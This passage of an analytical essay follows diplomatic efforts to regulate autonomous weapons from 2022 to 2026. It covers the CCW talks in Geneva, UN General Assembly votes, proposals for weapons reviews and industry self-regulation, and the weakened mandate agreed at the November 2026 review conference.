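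This correction makes the UN route more promising than the authors thought. Every UN member sits in both the committee and the Assembly, so supporters who win a majority in one can normally repeat it in the other. The authors' advice also fits the actual rules better than their description of them does. They wanted NATO and EU members to coordinate to find "broad majorities" in UN bodies, which would be of little use if one objection could block a resolution.

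The Assembly can convene treaty negotiations as well as pass resolutions. It did so for nuclear weapons, and Klare mentioned this as a possible route to a treaty on AWS. The authors discussed the Assembly mainly as a place for debate and for non-binding resolutions with political weight. They warned that states might make no more progress there than in Geneva, because most already favoured regulation but could not agree on the rules for human involvement.

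### Do the rules need the major powers?

The authors considered the political problem harder. They wrote that a resolution would need the support of "all the major powers" for regulation to be credible and enduring, and they feared that China might refuse to vote for a text that Russia opposed.

Taken literally, this condition gives Russia back the veto it would lose if the talks moved to the General Assembly. The German version is less strict. It requires the support of military great powers (*militärische Großmächte*) without the word "all", so a resolution backed by the United States and China might satisfy it. The authors presented the condition as obvious and did not argue for it at length. There is a good reason for it, since a treaty does not restrain the states most likely to build AWS if they don't join. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has this problem, as no nuclear-armed state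 has joined it.

Minor drew a different conclusion from this and thought that willing states should set legal standards through the General Assembly or a separate process, because such standards can influence other states even if some never join. That gives willing states a reason not to wait for the major powers, though it does not show that the major powers would change their behaviour.

In October 2022, Austria delivered a statement on AWS in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States, which had long opposed new binding rules. Boulanin saw the statement as a sign that even major military powers were willing to develop specific norms. But the signatories did not intend to start a process outside the CCW, and the United States, France and India still considered the CCW the best forum.

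### A code of conduct or a separate treaty

In February 2022, Vanessa Vohs, one of Hoffberger-Pippan's co-authors, made a case for softer instruments in *Seeking the Holy Grail*, a post she wrote alone for Völkerrechtsblog. She argued that states usually agree on CCW protocols only after a weapon has caused outrage, as booby traps and napalm did in the Vietnam War. She saw the protocol on blinding lasers as the exception, because states adopted it before anyone had committed atrocities with them. Since fully autonomous weapons were still in development, she thought a protocol on them unlikely.

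Her post contains a second exception, Protocol I, which bans weapons with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Vohs noted that no such weapon exists even today. She explained that the ban was easy to accept because the weapon offered little military advantage. AWS offer a considerable advantage, which is perhaps a better reason to doubt that states will ban them early.

Vohs recommended that the GGE adopt a code of conduct in 2022. France and Germany had suggested one in 2017, and the United States had presented its own version in 2021. Her model was the Montreux Document, a non-binding collection of good practices for private military companies that has some authority because the ICRC helped produce it. She also wanted legal experts to write a manual on how existing law applies to AWS, like the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations. Meanwhile, she thought governments that wanted regulation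 should start discussions outside the UN to put pressure on the Geneva talks, as Canada had done with landmines.

The code of conduct faced the same obstacle as a treaty, because the GGE would have had to adopt it by consensus. According to Vohs, Cuba had refused in 2021 to accept anything less than a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. An expert manual would have avoided this problem, because experts could have written it without any government's consent.

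Campaigners wanted a treaty process at once. After the March session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots declared that a process elsewhere had become inevitable. In *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), Richard Moyes of Article 36 drew the same conclusion from the July session. He accused Russia of vetoing all progress, but also criticised Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, which with four other states had asked the chair to describe the CCW as the only place for the discussion. The United States did not support this proposal, which took up half a day of the meeting.

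Moyes agreed with Hoffberger-Pippan's group that the Geneva talks were failing and that Germany was not keeping its promises, but they disagreed about Germany's allies. Her group thought Germany could achieve something only in close coordination with NATO partners. Moyes argued that German diplomats were "handcuffing themselves to less progressive partners" and should work with the states that already wanted a treaty. Her group mentioned that some states might start a process outside existing institutions, but did not recommend that Germany lead or join one.

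In a November 2024 working paper, Germany (2024) still called the GGE in Geneva the key international forum for the legal and humanitarian problems of autonomous weapons.

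## 2023 to 2026: a treaty without the major powers, and what states did

In April 2023, a few weeks before the GGE's next session, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vanessa Vohs published their article on the role of the arms industry. They thought the talks might end with non-binding standards, with a binding treaty, or with no agreement and companies regulating themselves. They thought the GGE had neglected companies, which do much of the work of developing AWS, so they asked what each outcome would require of industry. Their view of the major powers also differed from the one they had taken with Köhler a year earlier.

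### Non-binding standards and weapons reviews

Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States wanted non-binding standards based on legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to conduct these reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the authors counted its review process among the most rigorous.

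Because the duty starts with study and development, a review can reach companies long before they deliver a weapon. One firm may write the targeting algorithm and another may build it into the hardware, so a government that examines only the finished product starts too late. The authors conceded that an algorithm is not itself a weapon, but classed it as a "means of warfare", a term that includes software in the Tallinn Manual 2.0. They argued by analogy, since the manual's rule concerns software for cyberattacks. Their stronger, practical argument is that the firm that wrote an algorithm knows best how prone it is to error and how well it withstands an attack. The duty would cover only software meant to become part of a weapon system, not software for police equipment, for instance.

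Some legal scholars think a product escapes review at this early stage if a company develops it without government involvement. If the company then exports it to a country with weak reviews, perhaps nobody will examine it properly. The authors wanted states to read Article 36 together with their duty to ensure respect for IHL and their own export control laws.

A review before deployment may also be insufficient for systems that keep learning, because their software may later change in the field and produce behaviour that the reviewers never tested. The authors proposed periodic checks after deployment, although they acknowledged that the wording of Article 36 suggests a duty to review only beforehand. These checks could focus on how the algorithm had changed and whether it still met military and humanitarian requirements. The supplier would provide information about the algorithm and its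 data, and only a substantial change would require a new review. The Netherlands and the United States already carried out some reviews of this kind.

The authors also cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States presented in February 2023. It calls for monitoring self-learning or continuously updating military AI to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The authors took this as American recognition that such checks are necessary, but they wanted the GGE to make them mandatory, which a non-binding declaration cannot do. The governments most in favour of reviews also did not want a treaty, so this part of the proposal faced much the same obstacle as a protocol.

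### Self-regulation by companies

If states agreed on nothing, companies might still adopt voluntary standards. The authors cited the FCAS Forum, which brings together industry, scientists and civil society, as an example. They thought companies could adapt NATO's AI principles and add a commitment to transparency. Manufacturers often control the data behind a system, so a government that buys one may not be able to understand it well enough. A company could promise to share some of this data with its customers.

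But the forum is a place for discussion, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The authors recommended self-regulation mainly to build trust, and alongside government oversight.

### The case for a treaty without the major powers

Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs called it "rather improbable" that all parties to the CCW would agree on a protocol. They thought it "far more likely" that some states would start an independent process, which would certainly not include every state. Most states of the Global South, most prominently Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Palestine, wanted a binding treaty, as did several European countries.

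Such a treaty would probably require its members to outlaw the development, deployment, acquisition and proliferation of AWS that lack sufficient human control or judgment. To enforce this against companies, members would need national laws that provide for criminal penalties, civil lawsuits or both.

The authors expected two drawbacks. First, companies would face different rules depending on their location, because the major military powers would stay out. A member state might forbid one manufacturer to build a system that a competitor elsewhere could sell freely, which the authors feared would distort the market. Second, the treaty's terms would have to be precise enough for states to ensure compliance. The authors wanted to avoid diluted wording "at all costs", but doubted that even the supporters of a treaty could easily agree on a text.

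Precision matters more here than it did in the 2021 proposal, which left the details of human control to documents that states could revise. A general duty may be enough to guide an army that writes its own detailed orders, but a prosecutor who charges a company would have to show what level of control the law required and why the product did not meet it.

Despite these drawbacks, the authors concluded that the absence of the major powers "should certainly not prevent" supporters from pursuing a treaty, which would signal that at least some states were willing to go further. They added that it was paramount to keep cooperating with the states that preferred non-binding rules.

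The authors did not explain why a treaty would not need the support of all the major powers, when in 2022 they and Köhler had considered such support necessary for a UN resolution. They argued that a partial treaty would send a signal, not that it would restrain China, Russia or the United States. They left open how much that signal would be worth if the states building most of these weapons ignored it.

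### The 2024 lecture and the end of her public record

On 25 June 2024 Hoffberger-Pippan gave an online lecture on paths to regulation with Andreas Bilgeri, a diplomat at Austria's mission to the UN in Geneva. The CAIML announcement attributes the lack of progress in Geneva mostly to Russia and says states had therefore turned to other forums. It names the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council as the most notable options. Both bodies decide by majority. The Council deals with human rights, which also apply to policing, an area Article 36 reviews do not cover.

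The announcement may not be in Hoffberger-Pippan's own words, so it is weak evidence of which forum she preferred. She seems to have made no later public statement on the prospects for a treaty, so her view of the events of 2025 and 2026 is unknown. European Forum Alpbach listed her as a speaker in 2025, but the listing contains no remarks on a treaty's prospects.

### The General Assembly votes

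The Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice, first in the First Committee and then in plenary, where the decision becomes final. According to the CAIML announcement, 164 states supported the first resolution on AWS, but that is the committee figure. In plenary, 152 states voted for it.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
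| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

Small differences between the columns are weak evidence of policy changes, because delegations sometimes miss a vote. In 2024, for example, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada brought the total from 161 to 166, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the First Committee, according to the campaign's announcement *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

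Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution in plenary, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine abstained. So did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, which all belong to both NATO and the EU. Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors had hoped in 2022 that these two organisations would help build broad majorities at the UN, but the members of both were still divided two years later.

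Voting for such a resolution is easier than joining a treaty, because the texts asked for rather little. The first stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns about AWS, and Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes it as a step towards a legal framework. The second arranged talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the third called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. None of the three opened treaty negotiations. The supporters could have outvoted Russia, but they used their votes to put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva.

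The New York consultations of 12 and 13 May 2025 followed the same approach. Austria (2025), which had put forward the 2024 resolution, called them a bridge between the Assembly and the CCW, and suggested that states outside the CCW join it or attend as observers. This was quite different from the independent process that Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs had thought likely.

### The GGE's text of 2026

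The GGE had meanwhile received a new mandate in November 2023 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this a carefully crafted formula when he briefed the New York meeting, in remarks published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that rejected one could work on the same text without deciding what it would become.

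The arrangement produced some agreement on substance. In the December 2025 version of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), delegations provisionally described a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is close to the Red Cross definition. It doesn't require a system to be able to change its own mission, a condition China had wanted in 2022. The text kept the word "lethal", to which Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors had objected.

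The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026) of in den Bosch's later remarks to diplomats preparing the review conference. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement the next day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, whose organisation Lex International campaigns for binding rules, blames the United States and Russia for weakening the report.

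The states agreed on elements that could go into either a treaty or a non-binding document, and left the choice to the review conference in November. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs had not considered this kind of outcome.

### The Secretary-General's deadline

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to agree on legally binding rules by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, at one point describes the target as a deadline for launching negotiations. That target would have been easier to meet than the original, but states missed it too. By the time the review conference opened, Guterres was asking delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

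### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Russia objected to the agenda when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in the article *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the talks continued informally to get around its veto.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference start negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign's announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

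NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) recounts that the United States proposed five more years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. In 2023, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs had listed four of these six states as supporters of non-binding standards, so the division had changed little.

Russia went further and opposed any negotiations. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept them. The American proposal would at least have led to guidelines, whereas Russia objected even to the verb describing the delegates' task.

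Germany and France took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both positions fit their joint 2021 paper, which had left the legal form open.

Løvold describes how the text changed during the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording in dispute. On Friday afternoon a draft appeared for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. The supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step:

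- a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements
- an instrument that states would "negotiate" by consensus and that would include prohibitions and restrictions
- an instrument that states would "elaborate" by consensus, without any mention of prohibitions or restrictions

The combination of binding and non-binding parts resembled the design that Hoffberger-Pippan and her colleagues had suggested in 2021. In 2026 it briefly served as a compromise between the two camps, but the compromise failed before morning.

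Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The rules it proposes may be binding or optional, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The verb "elaborate" does not by itself rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when, on a Russian proposal, it set up the committee that drafted the UN convention against cybercrime. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious, because it leaves open whether the instrument will forbid anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

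The forecast that a CCW protocol was improbable had held for more than three years. The prediction of an independent process is harder to judge because Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs gave no date by which it would begin. By early December 2026, there was no sign of treaty negotiations outside the CCW. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. These countries were among the most likely organisers of a separate treaty, but they had accepted a weak mandate inside the CCW rather than an open break.

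Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules must now look outside the convention. A separate process would avoid the veto, but states would still find it difficult to agree on precise terms. If they wait for the experts' report instead, Russia, the United States or any other party could still block a protocol in 2028.
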